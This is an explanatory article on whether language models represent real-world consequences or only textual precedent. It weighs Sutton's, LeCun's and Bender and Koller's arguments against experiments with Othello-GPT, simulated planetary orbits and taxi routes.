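# Whether language models track consequences and real-world constraints or only precedent in text

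## The claim, its versions and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in a text. Developers train it on a very large amount of existing writing, and usually train it further to follow instructions and use software tools. Researchers disagree about what it learns from that writing. Critics hold that it learns what people tend to write, not what happens in the world. On this view, its reasoning follows precedent (what usually came after similar wording in the training text) even when this differs from the consequence (what actually follows from an event or action). Some describe this as "statistical precedent rather than physical consequence". The phrase has no known author, but several people have put forward the idea, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

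### Sutton's version

Richard Sutton made the strongest statement of the claim in a September 2025 interview, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system tries things and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives.

Patel began by objecting that a network that can imitate trillions of tokens of internet text must have built a model of the world. Sutton disagreed. He said that people have models of the world and that language models mimic people. In his view, language models can therefore predict what people will say, but they "don't have the ability to predict what will happen".

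Sutton's argument rests on the idea of ground truth. Someone who predicts an event can wait and see whether it happens. Sutton argued that nothing comparable shows whether a language model's reply in conversation is right or wrong, because the model has no goal that one reply would serve better than another. Patel suggested that next-token prediction was the goal, but Sutton disagreed because predicting tokens changes nothing outside the network. Many of his colleagues regard text training as a source of prior knowledge that gives later learning from experience a head start. Sutton rejected this view too, arguing that a prior is a first guess about the truth and so cannot exist in a framework that contains no truth.

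Finally, Patel pointed out that one can ask a model what a user will probably say next. Sutton agreed that the model would answer well, but he denied that the answer was a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model will not change if the user says something unexpected. In his view, the next token is what the model should say, not a prediction of how the world will respond. He made an exception for mathematics, where consequences can be computed.

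### Next-token prediction and world models

Both sides lean on two technical ideas. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network works through existing documents and at each point gives a probability to every possible next token:

P(next token | earlier tokens)

The upright bar means "given". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to give a higher probability to the tokens that came next. Two kinds of training usually follow. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. Training on outcomes scores the model's own attempts at a task with a check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, and adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that passed.

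A world model predicts something else:

P(next state | state, action)

The state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, such as the position on a chessboard, or the height, speed and material of a falling cup. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of computer vision and the other prominent critic of language models, defines the term the same way. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him describing a system that takes the present state and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. Anyone with such a system can plan by testing actions in it before taking them in the world.

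In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) compare the two formulas and find that the first leaves out the action. Wet streets and umbrellas often appear together in writing, so someone who had only read text could predict one from the other. Knowing that opening an umbrella does not wet the street is a different piece of knowledge. Statisticians write the first kind of knowledge as P(Y | X) and the second as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone brings X about rather than merely observing it.

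The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), and some developers use it for software that generates explorable video scenes. Richard Sutton thinks that meaning is far too narrow. In a July 2026 talk, reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he gave the example of asking a world model whether he would be happy if he took a certain job. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates a weak sense of the term from a strong one. A network has a world model in the weak sense if a researcher can read the state of the world off its internal activity. In the strong sense, the representation must also be coherent, the network must use it, and it must carry over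 to new situations.

### LeCun: text is too narrow a record

LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. In an interview clip that circulated in November 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child takes in through sight. He estimates that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, or 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes a token, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone.

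LeCun also gives a reason why the missing part is hard to supply. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said in Paris in July 2026 that predicting the next word is tractable but predicting the next frame of a video pixel by pixel is not, because most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable. His own systems therefore predict an abstract summary of the scene and discard the rest.

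The arithmetic gives the conclusion only weak support. It shows that a small child and a large language model have received similar amounts of data, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can get out of that data. One second of vision mostly repeats the second before, and children born blind miss nearly all of those 115 terabytes and still learn that cups fall. LeCun's stronger argument is that writers leave out what every reader knows, so the most reliable facts about objects may be the ones least often written down. This argument is weaker for systems that also take in images and sound, as many current models do. LeCun also claimed at Brown that almost none of today's agents (models that act through tools over many steps) can predict the outcome of their actions. Testing that claim requires measuring how well agents make such predictions.

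### Bender and Koller: form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) make an older argument, from linguistics, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as the observable side of language (marks, sounds or bytes) and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to communicate. On their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. They argue that a system given only forms has one side of the relation and cannot work out the other, however many forms it is given.

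Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, and eventually cuts the line and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies with praise that B used to give after similar wording. Then a bear chases A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave the bear scenario to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

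A second thought experiment in the paper is less famous than the octopus but more useful, because its result can be checked. Suppose a network trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no inputs, outputs or compiler, and someone then asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller think it can't succeed, because nothing in the code shows what running it does. Meaning and consequence are the same here, since the meaning of a program is the map from its inputs to its outputs. Anyone can check the network's answer by running the program.

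Bender and Koller restrict their thesis to systems trained only to predict strings. They accept that a learner could acquire meaning to the extent that its data contain grounding. They also acknowledge that real Java code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, but add that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise these tests.

Van Duijn and colleagues collect the replies. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which text does contain. People understand prime numbers, for example, without ever having perceived one. Mandelkern and Linzen observe that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been near it because they belong to a community that uses the word. A model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to it for the same reason. Pavlick prefers studying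 the networks' internal workings to arguing about the question. In a 2022 survey, researchers in the field were split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The reply: text is a trace of events

Sutton, LeCun, and Bender and Koller all infer what the network must lack from what its training data lack. The main objection in principle is that this inference doesn't hold, because people write about things that happened, and a good way to predict what they write is to work out what happened.

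Take a story that contains the sentences "The cup slid off the table. Anna went to fetch the". If the cup was china, "broom" is a likely next word. If a sentence three pages back made it a steel camping cup, "broom" becomes much less likely. In general, with s for the possible states of the world behind the text,

P(next token | earlier tokens) = Σ P(next token | s, earlier tokens) × P(s | earlier tokens),

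where the sum runs over all the states s. This is ordinary probability theory and holds for any text whatever. The network need not carry out the sum. But to get the left side right in every context, it has to respond to clues about the cup as if it had. Better prediction therefore rewards keeping track of the state.

When a witness honestly reports what happened next, predicting the report requires predicting the event, which partly weakens Sutton's contrast between predicting people and predicting events. The two tasks differ when people are mistaken, lie, say nothing or have never looked.

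How much training rewards a model for tracking a fact about the world depends on how often that fact changes what comes next in the text, so the reward is sometimes very small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 of every 100 cups that fall in the training text are china and break, while the other is steel and doesn't. If a network ignores the material and always gives "broke" a probability of 99 per cent, its average loss is only 0.08 bits per fallen cup higher than that of a network that tracks the material perfectly. If half the cups were steel, ignoring the material would add one bit, more than twelve times as much.

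Different states of the world can produce the same words, so Alaswad and colleagues argue that text alone does not fully determine which state produced it, and that more text may not solve this problem. They cite studies that found an internal picture of the world in language models, but argue that nothing in the training objective forces that picture to be causally consistent.

Their own experiment offers evidence on both sides. They invented a game, FLUX, whose rules exist only as written English, and compiled the rules into a simulator. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator won about 79 per cent of their games. Language models working from the text won 11 per cent, and their faults included making invalid moves and losing track of the state. But the winning agents had practised the game itself, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having an explicit state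 from the effect of extensive training. The simulator also shows that the text contained enough information to reconstruct the game's dynamics, even though the language models played poorly when working from it.

### Patel's reply, and why argument runs out

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel accepts that pretraining teaches a network what a human was likely to say, but argues that this imitation can obviously help the network learn from ground truth afterwards. Developers have used training on outcomes to produce models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole working applications. Nobody could have done this starting from random weights, and human text supplied the reasonable starting point that was needed. He compares text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was the only way to get from the water wheel to the solar panel.

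Patel considers it a semantic question whether to call this starting point a world model or a model of humans. He objects to defining "world model" by the process someone thinks is necessary to build one, when the natural test is what the model can do. That seems right, and it exposes a weakness in Sutton's case, because Sutton goes rather quickly from how a network learned to conclusions about what it can predict. But Patel is mainly defending a route to better systems. He leaves open how far any particular model's answers depend on consequences, and he concedes that current models learn nothing from the world while in use.

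The two arguments are compatible. The critics show that next-token training does not guarantee a model of the world, and the reply shows that such training can reward one. A real network, with finite size and patchy data, could learn such a model fully, partly or not at all. The result could also differ for cups, chess and chemistry, and only experiments can determine what a network has learned in each case.

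### Three questions in one

An experiment needs a definite question, and the claim that language models follow precedent contains three.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching existing text, while training on outcomes rewards it for passing a check. Sutton's remarks about goals and ground truth concern what the training rewarded, and one can settle them by reading how the developers built the model.

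*What do the answers depend on?* When a model says that a cup will break, its answer may depend on the cup's material, or it may say the same of any cup. Knowing how the model was trained does not settle which is true. Sutton's line about predicting what will happen, LeCun's charge about agents, and Bender and Koller's Java test all concern this question.

A model can change in the short term or the long term when real-world results show that it was wrong. An error message that the model reads while it works can change its next step, but this feedback in context doesn't change its weights. Van Duijn and colleagues note that feedback reaches the weights only if developers use the record of the episode for further training.

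A system can work out consequences without learning from them, or learn from them without working them out. A traditional chess program calculates the consequences of each move exactly, using rules that a programmer typed in, but it did not learn from experience and will not learn from losing. A music service that updates its recommendations every night based on what listeners skipped learns constantly from its mistakes, yet it may represent nothing about music. Evidence that language models do not learn during use is therefore not evidence that they ignore consequences. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts what will happen to every cup may still learn nothing when one breaks.

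By 2026 Sutton's argument was mainly about learning. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, in July to found his own, Oak Lab. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's interview with him and his co-founder, he responds to the suggestion that chatbots already learn about their users by saying that "their weights never change". The two base this argument on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that every agent must rely on approximations and keep revising them for the part of the world it is in. The argument would count equally against a system trained entirely in a simulator, so it no longer has much to do with text.

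Sutton is warmer about language models here than his reputation suggests. He calls them an amazing scientific breakthrough and puts fluent language at 20 per cent or a quarter of intelligence. Javed grants that new context changes what a model does next, and mentions that the weights of Cursor's code autocomplete do change with use, in batches pooled from many users. Sutton also says that no one in the field has yet built a system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he half expects a counterexample. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the dynamics of Go and Atari games and planned with what it learned, seems to be one. Javed narrows the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. In a July interview with reporters, which 金 (2026) published as *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton described the arrival of agents as a turning point back towards learning from experience.

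LeCun has stayed closer to his original complaint. In Seoul on 12 October 2026 he said that language is easy for machines and the real world is hard, and that the next breakthrough will come from systems that can predict the physical world. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) also reports that he credited next-word prediction with excellent results in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. Both men now run companies that offer the alternative.

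### Telling precedent from consequence

The question a simple experiment can address is what a model's answers depend on. This is difficult to test because precedent in text and real consequences usually agree. People write that dropped china breaks because it does, so a model that gives this answer could be relying on either. The experimenter has to separate the two, and there are two ways to do so.

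One way to test the claim is to keep the wording of a question and change the fact that decides the answer. For example, "A china cup falls off a table on to a stone floor. Does it break?" can be asked again with a steel cup. This is a paired test, in which two questions differ only in the deciding fact. The other way is to keep the fact and change the wording. The china cup may fall in a police report, a nursery rhyme or a physics exercise, and it breaks in all of them. When both tests are used, a model's answers may change with the fact, the wording, both or neither.

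| When china becomes steel | When only the wording changes | What this would show |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes, correctly | The answer stays the same | The answer depends on the deciding fact, at least across the cases tried |
| The answer changes, correctly, in some wordings | The answer shifts | The fact has some influence, but the wording can override it |
| The answer does not change | The answer stays the same | The model has a fixed default, such as "things that fall off tables break" |
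| The answer does not change | The answer shifts | The answer depends on the wording and the fact plays no part |

A fixed default answer is the easiest pattern to mistake for knowledge. A model that always answers "it breaks" gets half the questions right, and its answers are consistent. Giving credit only when the model answers both questions in a pair correctly solves this problem. The fixed default then scores zero, and random guessing scores a quarter on average.

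A good score on plain cups would still prove little, because the words "china" and "steel" have their own precedents in text, where "china" often appears near "shattered". In a demanding test, the familiar association suggests the wrong answer. For example, the steel cup could have a white glaze and a floral pattern, so that guests take it for china. The china cup could land on a mattress, or the cup could be made of an invented material whose properties the question states only once, a paragraph earlier. The answer based on precedent then differs from the one based on consequences, and the model has to choose between them.

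Many results of this kind fall in the second row of the table. Van Duijn and colleagues report a study by McCoy and others in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded messages in a simple cipher. Although the rule stayed the same, GPT-4 got 51 per cent right when the hidden message was a likely English sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. A gap that wide is hard to reconcile with a firm grasp of the rule, even though people also misread what they do not expect. Later models that reason at length before they answer do much better, but the probability of the message still affects their performance. On EWoK, a collection of paired questions about basic physical and social facts, language models performed below human level.

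Cognitive scientists separate competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A wrong answer therefore does not by itself show that a model can't track consequences, because the model may have failed on an unfamiliar question format. One check is to skip the written answer and measure whether, and by how much, the model gives "broke" a higher probability in a sentence about a china cup than in the same sentence about a steel one.

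Asking a model about cups in a single session won't show whether it learns, however many cups the questions cover. The experimenter also has to tell the model what happened. For example, the experimenter could say that the steel cup shattered, ask about the next cup from the same box, and then ask again in a new conversation, where anything carried over could only come from the model's weights.

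## What sequence prediction recovers from Othello moves and planetary orbits

Bender and Koller's Java example concerns a network trained on code but never shown a program running. Researchers have since built simpler experiments of the same kind, using sequences produced by rules they know exactly. Some use lists of moves from the board game Othello, and others use the positions of planets. The networks are small, start from random weights and train only on these sequences. Their results can't show what a large language model has learned about the world, but they do test the general claim that a system trained to predict the next token learns only what usually comes next.

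### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, four of which hold discs at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The written record of a game lists only the squares where the players placed their discs, so anyone who wants to know the colour of a particular disc at move 40 has to replay the game.

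In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue such lists. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later study of the network, gives its size as 25.3 million weights. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. Li and colleagues did not build in the facts that the squares form a grid, that discs have colours or that some moves are illegal.

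Li and colleagues trained one copy of their model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. When they gave it the beginning of a new game, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Another copy, trained on the roughly 140,000 championship games they had, predicted illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time.

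Memorization can't explain these scores. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network without the games that begin with one particular move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Some test boards had come up in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the network is given only the moves.

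To find out what the network was doing instead, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small second network trained to read one fact from the first network's internal activity, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only add up the internal signals with fixed weightings, misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares, while a slightly more flexible probe misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent. Because a flexible probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, Li and colleagues also tried it on a network with random weights, where it misclassified a quarter of the squares. Most of the reconstruction therefore happened in the trained network rather than in the probe.

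A network could still contain a representation of the board without using it to predict moves. Li and colleagues tested this by stopping the network partway through a calculation, altering its internal signals until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and letting the calculation finish. If the network relied on its board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. A network unaffected by the edits would have averaged 2.68.

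This is a paired test inside the network, because the list of moves stays the same and only the deciding fact changes. Li and colleagues also edited 1,000 boards into arrangements that no legal game can reach. The average fell to 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for a network that ignored the edits. No training game can have contained those boards, so this result is hard to explain by precedent.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT, which predicts moves for both players in turn, stores each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Li and colleagues had looked for black and white discs instead. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with only 75 per cent for a probe for black and white.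 The board also became much simpler to edit, since adding a single fixed vector to the network's signals at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner. These edits left 0.10 errors per position.

The result holds under a stricter check. Many discs never change colour, so a probe could get most squares right without any information about flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the true board with the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped. The "mine" and "yours" probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between that simpler board's score and a perfect score, so the network represents the effects of flips.

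Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one at which its whole board became correct. This does not fit a simple account in which the network works out the board and then reads the legal moves from it. Few squares are empty that late in a game and many of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its late-game moves in the right way, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several methods that work in parallel.

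### Does the network learn new tasks in terms of the board?

Othello-GPT has a world model at least in the weak sense, and the edits show that it uses it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test: if a network has found the rules behind its training data, it should be able to use them on a new task. They compare sequence predictors with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses and could therefore predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that had nothing to do with orbits.

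A few examples always fit more than one general rule, so every learner has to extrapolate. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to learn. Vafa and colleagues measure inductive bias by fine-tuning a network on small invented tasks and checking which situations it then treats alike.

Their simplest world is a walk along a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. The state is the walker's current position. "Right, right, left" and "right, pause" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. Vafa and colleagues give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples, and ask it to label other walks. They do this 100 times with fresh labels and calculate two scores:

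R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R-IB is the inductive bias towards respecting state. A network that relies on position should always give "right, right, left" and "right, pause" the same label. If a network does so in 80 of the 100 rounds, its raw score for this pair is 0.8, but guessing would have scored 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale scores so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect, which turns 0.8 into 0.6.

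D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, compares walks that end in different places, such as positions 2 and 3. Random labelling gives two positions the same label half the time, so even a perfect network gives the two walks the same answer in about 50 of the 100 rounds. A raw D-IB of 0.5 is therefore rescaled to 1. If the network gives them the same answer in 70 rounds, its raw score is 0.3 and its rescaled score is 0.6.

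Each score is easy to get on its own. A network that answers 0 to everything has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, while one that answers at random does well on D-IB and has an R-IB of 0. Vafa and colleagues also ran the test on networks that started the new tasks from random weights, to show how much pretraining on sequences had contributed. These are the transformer's scores:

| World | Pretrained on sequences? | R-IB | D-IB |
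|---|---|---|---|
| Line of five positions | No | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Line of five positions | Yes | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello | No | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello | Yes | 0.703 | 0.624 |

The pretrained transformer's top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and 99.9 per cent of the time in Othello. (The Othello figure comes from the appendix. The main text gives about 90 per cent in one place and nearly 100 in another.) Yet pretraining on 20 million games of Othello did not improve its R-IB, meaning it was no more likely to treat two routes to the same board alike. Pretraining also lowered its D-IB considerably, meaning it was more likely to confuse different boards.

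The choice of network matters even here. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.782 and 0.921 on the line, far above the transformer. Its running memory suits a task that consists of updating a position. All the designs did worse on longer lines, and they did worse on Othello than on the line.

The Othello result is narrow because it comes from 210 openings of ten moves each and the scores depend on how much fine-tuning data the network receives. With 500 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's R-IB fell to 0.578 and its D-IB rose to 0.853. The random labels are also an odd target for learning. A network that stores a board square by square will tend to give similar labels to boards that differ by one disc. This lowers D-IB, although it is a sensible guess for most real questions about a board. The objection does not apply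 to R-IB, because two identical boards should get the same label however the network stores them.

Pretraining did help with more natural questions. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict which colour had more discs on the board, pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent. It also raised accuracy from 85.5 to 96.5 per cent in predicting whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board. So the network had learned something about boards that helped with new tasks, but it lacked a strong tendency to treat the board as the only thing that matters.

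### Why the network merges some boards

Vafa and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the fact that two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, so a network that only has to name a legal move doesn't need to tell them apart. They call the grouping of states by their legal next moves the next-token coarsening. On the five-position line it has three groups, since position 1 rules out a step left, position 5 rules out a step right, and positions 2, 3 and 4 allow every move.

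To test this idea, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for the first group and 0.625 for the second. The second group scored higher for all five network designs, both on the line and in Othello. The researchers also fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board. It often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one.

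The coarsening can't be the whole explanation. The transformer without pretraining scored 0.843 over all pairs, so 0.625 is still low, even though those pairs differ in their legal moves.

A network trained this way must represent more than which moves are currently legal. On the line, the same steps are legal at positions 2 and 3, but two steps right lead to the end only from position 3. A network that didn't distinguish the two positions would soon predict an illegal step.

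Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, worked out how training passes such information back. A transformer's internal signals at one point in a sequence can improve through three routes:

- They help to predict the very next token.
- Later points in the sequence look back at them, so they help to predict later tokens.
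- The network uses the same weights at every point, so a calculation that is useful at one point also runs at the others.

All three routes can lead a network to represent a square that affects which moves are legal now, but only the last two can do so for other squares. Rofin and colleagues retrained an Othello network and measured how strongly each route pushed it towards representing each kind of square. The total push was between 12 and 19 for squares that mattered to the next move and between 4 and 10 for the rest, in units that are meaningful only for this comparison. As expected, probes were also less accurate on the squares that did not matter to the next move.

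This reconciles the two sets of Othello results fairly well. The network represents the board because it will need it later, but does so less precisely where nothing depends on it yet. This also fits the calculation for the china and steel cups, where tracking a fact that rarely mattered helped the network little. A network could therefore accurately represent the facts that decide the next token in its training data, but poorly represent facts that would matter for some other purpose.

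### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

The orbit experiment tests whether a model can recover a law that governs the positions it sees but is not displayed in them, whereas the state of an Othello game is something a person can draw. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded each as a sequence of positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

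The model predicted the positions of planets in solar systems it had never seen with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. Even a hundred steps ahead, the model's mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

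Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force. For our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on many more systems and analysed its predictions with symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers.

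They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). None resembled Newton's law. As a check, they gave a very simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and it predicted the force at a new point from the two most similar points in its data. Symbolic regression on those predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. So the method could find the correct formula, although the program's task was easier than the network's, which required inferring the state from positions.

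A possible weakness in the design is that the positions contained almost no information about a planet's mass, which the formula for the force requires. A planet's orbit around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in three ways. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that the masses no longer mattered. In the larger test, they included two correct forces from every orbit in the fine-tuning data, from which the network could have inferred the effect of the masses. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and this time the formula was m₁ / exp(r), which is simpler but still wrong.

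In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tried a similar task on three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a physics expert but called the forces "outcomes" and did not explain what they were. Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression found simpler formulas than it had for the small network, but again not Newton's.

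All three models' training data certainly included Newton's law. Within one solar system the masses stay constant, so each outcome was a fixed number divided by the squared distance, and a physicist who tried the inverse-square law would have solved the problem from a single known value. The models seem to have failed to recognise that a familiar law applied when the familiar words were missing. The test was small and the models date from the first half of 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would do.

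### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied directly to this result in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026). They argue that the orbit network failed because of three choices about its design and training, and that changing them leads a transformer to represent forces.

Dividing a coordinate into 7,000 bins turns neighbouring places into separate symbols, and each symbol starts with its own random set of numbers inside the network. Before training, bin 3,500 is no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues tested the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. They used a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from the bin's internal numbers, and the R² was about 0.86. The network had learned the rough layout of space, but a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without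 accurate distances, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

Using fewer bins helps a great deal. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. But fewer bins also means coarser positions, so the choice involves a trade-off.

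Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the problem, since 3.50 is already close to 3.51, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the poor results to accumulating errors. A network that predicts an orbit step by step feeds each prediction back in as input, so small errors grow, and in their tests the planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Bins hide this error growth by rounding each prediction to a permitted value. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

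The better predictor still did not find Newton's forces. That required a shorter memory. In Newton's mechanics the present position and velocity settle what happens next, and two successive positions are enough to estimate the velocity. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one transformer that could see only the last two positions and another that could see the last 100.

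| Window | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network's context window held two past positions, a linear probe could read the gravitational force from its activations almost perfectly. When the window held 100, the probe could instead read the length, width and orientation of the orbit's ellipse. The network had apparently fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, as Kepler did. Windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

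The network with the long window also predicted more accurately. With only two positions, an error in either one badly distorts the estimated velocity, while errors average out over 100 positions. Better prediction therefore does not always lead to deeper laws, since choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing Kepler's laws over Newton's.

Liu and colleagues show that the network's design determines which description it finds, but they do not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Every orbit in their data is around the same star, so the force depends only on position and the network never has to infer a mass. They use probes to look for the force, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use it on a new task. They also chose the window of two positions already knowing the form of Newton's law, and someone investigating an unknown law would not know how much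 of the past to hide.

Neither network fits the critics' description very well. Continuing a planet's own ellipse gives the right consequence for an undisturbed planet, and it differs from repeating what planets usually do. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, the old ellipse would immediately be wrong, while a network that calculates from the last two positions could continue from the new ones. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of advantage in unfamiliar situations but did not test for it. Their data, like those of Vafa and colleagues, contain no actions or disturbances, so training did not reward learning their effects.

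### Other ways to train, and other kinds of model

If next-token prediction blurs distinctions, an obvious remedy is to make the network predict further ahead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, using simulated road networks and real taxi routes in Manhattan. Their mathematical analysis agrees with the Othello findings. It shows that next-token training mainly draws together the network's representations of histories that share the same next token. Training on several future tokens also draws together the representations of histories that lead to the same later place, which is closer to what a map requires.

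But training a model to predict two steps ahead introduces a new error. Suppose the training data contain two routes, from A through C to E and from B through D to E. A simple model trained this way learns that C and D both lead to E, then strengthens a link from A to D, although the data contain no such road. Zhong and colleagues reduced these false shortcuts by also training the network to predict the internal state it would reach after reading the real intermediate steps.

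In the taxi experiments, extra training helped, but the network was still far from having a map of the city. A transformer trained on next tokens produced valid routes for 99.3 per cent of new journeys. When the experimenters gave each turn a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a different legal one, only 69.2 per cent of its routes remained valid and reached the destination. The best extra training raised this to 73.3 per cent. The experimenters also compared pairs of routes that arrive at the same junction on the way to the same destination. A network with an accurate map would accept the same continuations after both. The next-token transformer accepted only 10.8 per cent of one route's continuations after the other, and the network with the best extra training accepted 14.3 per cent.

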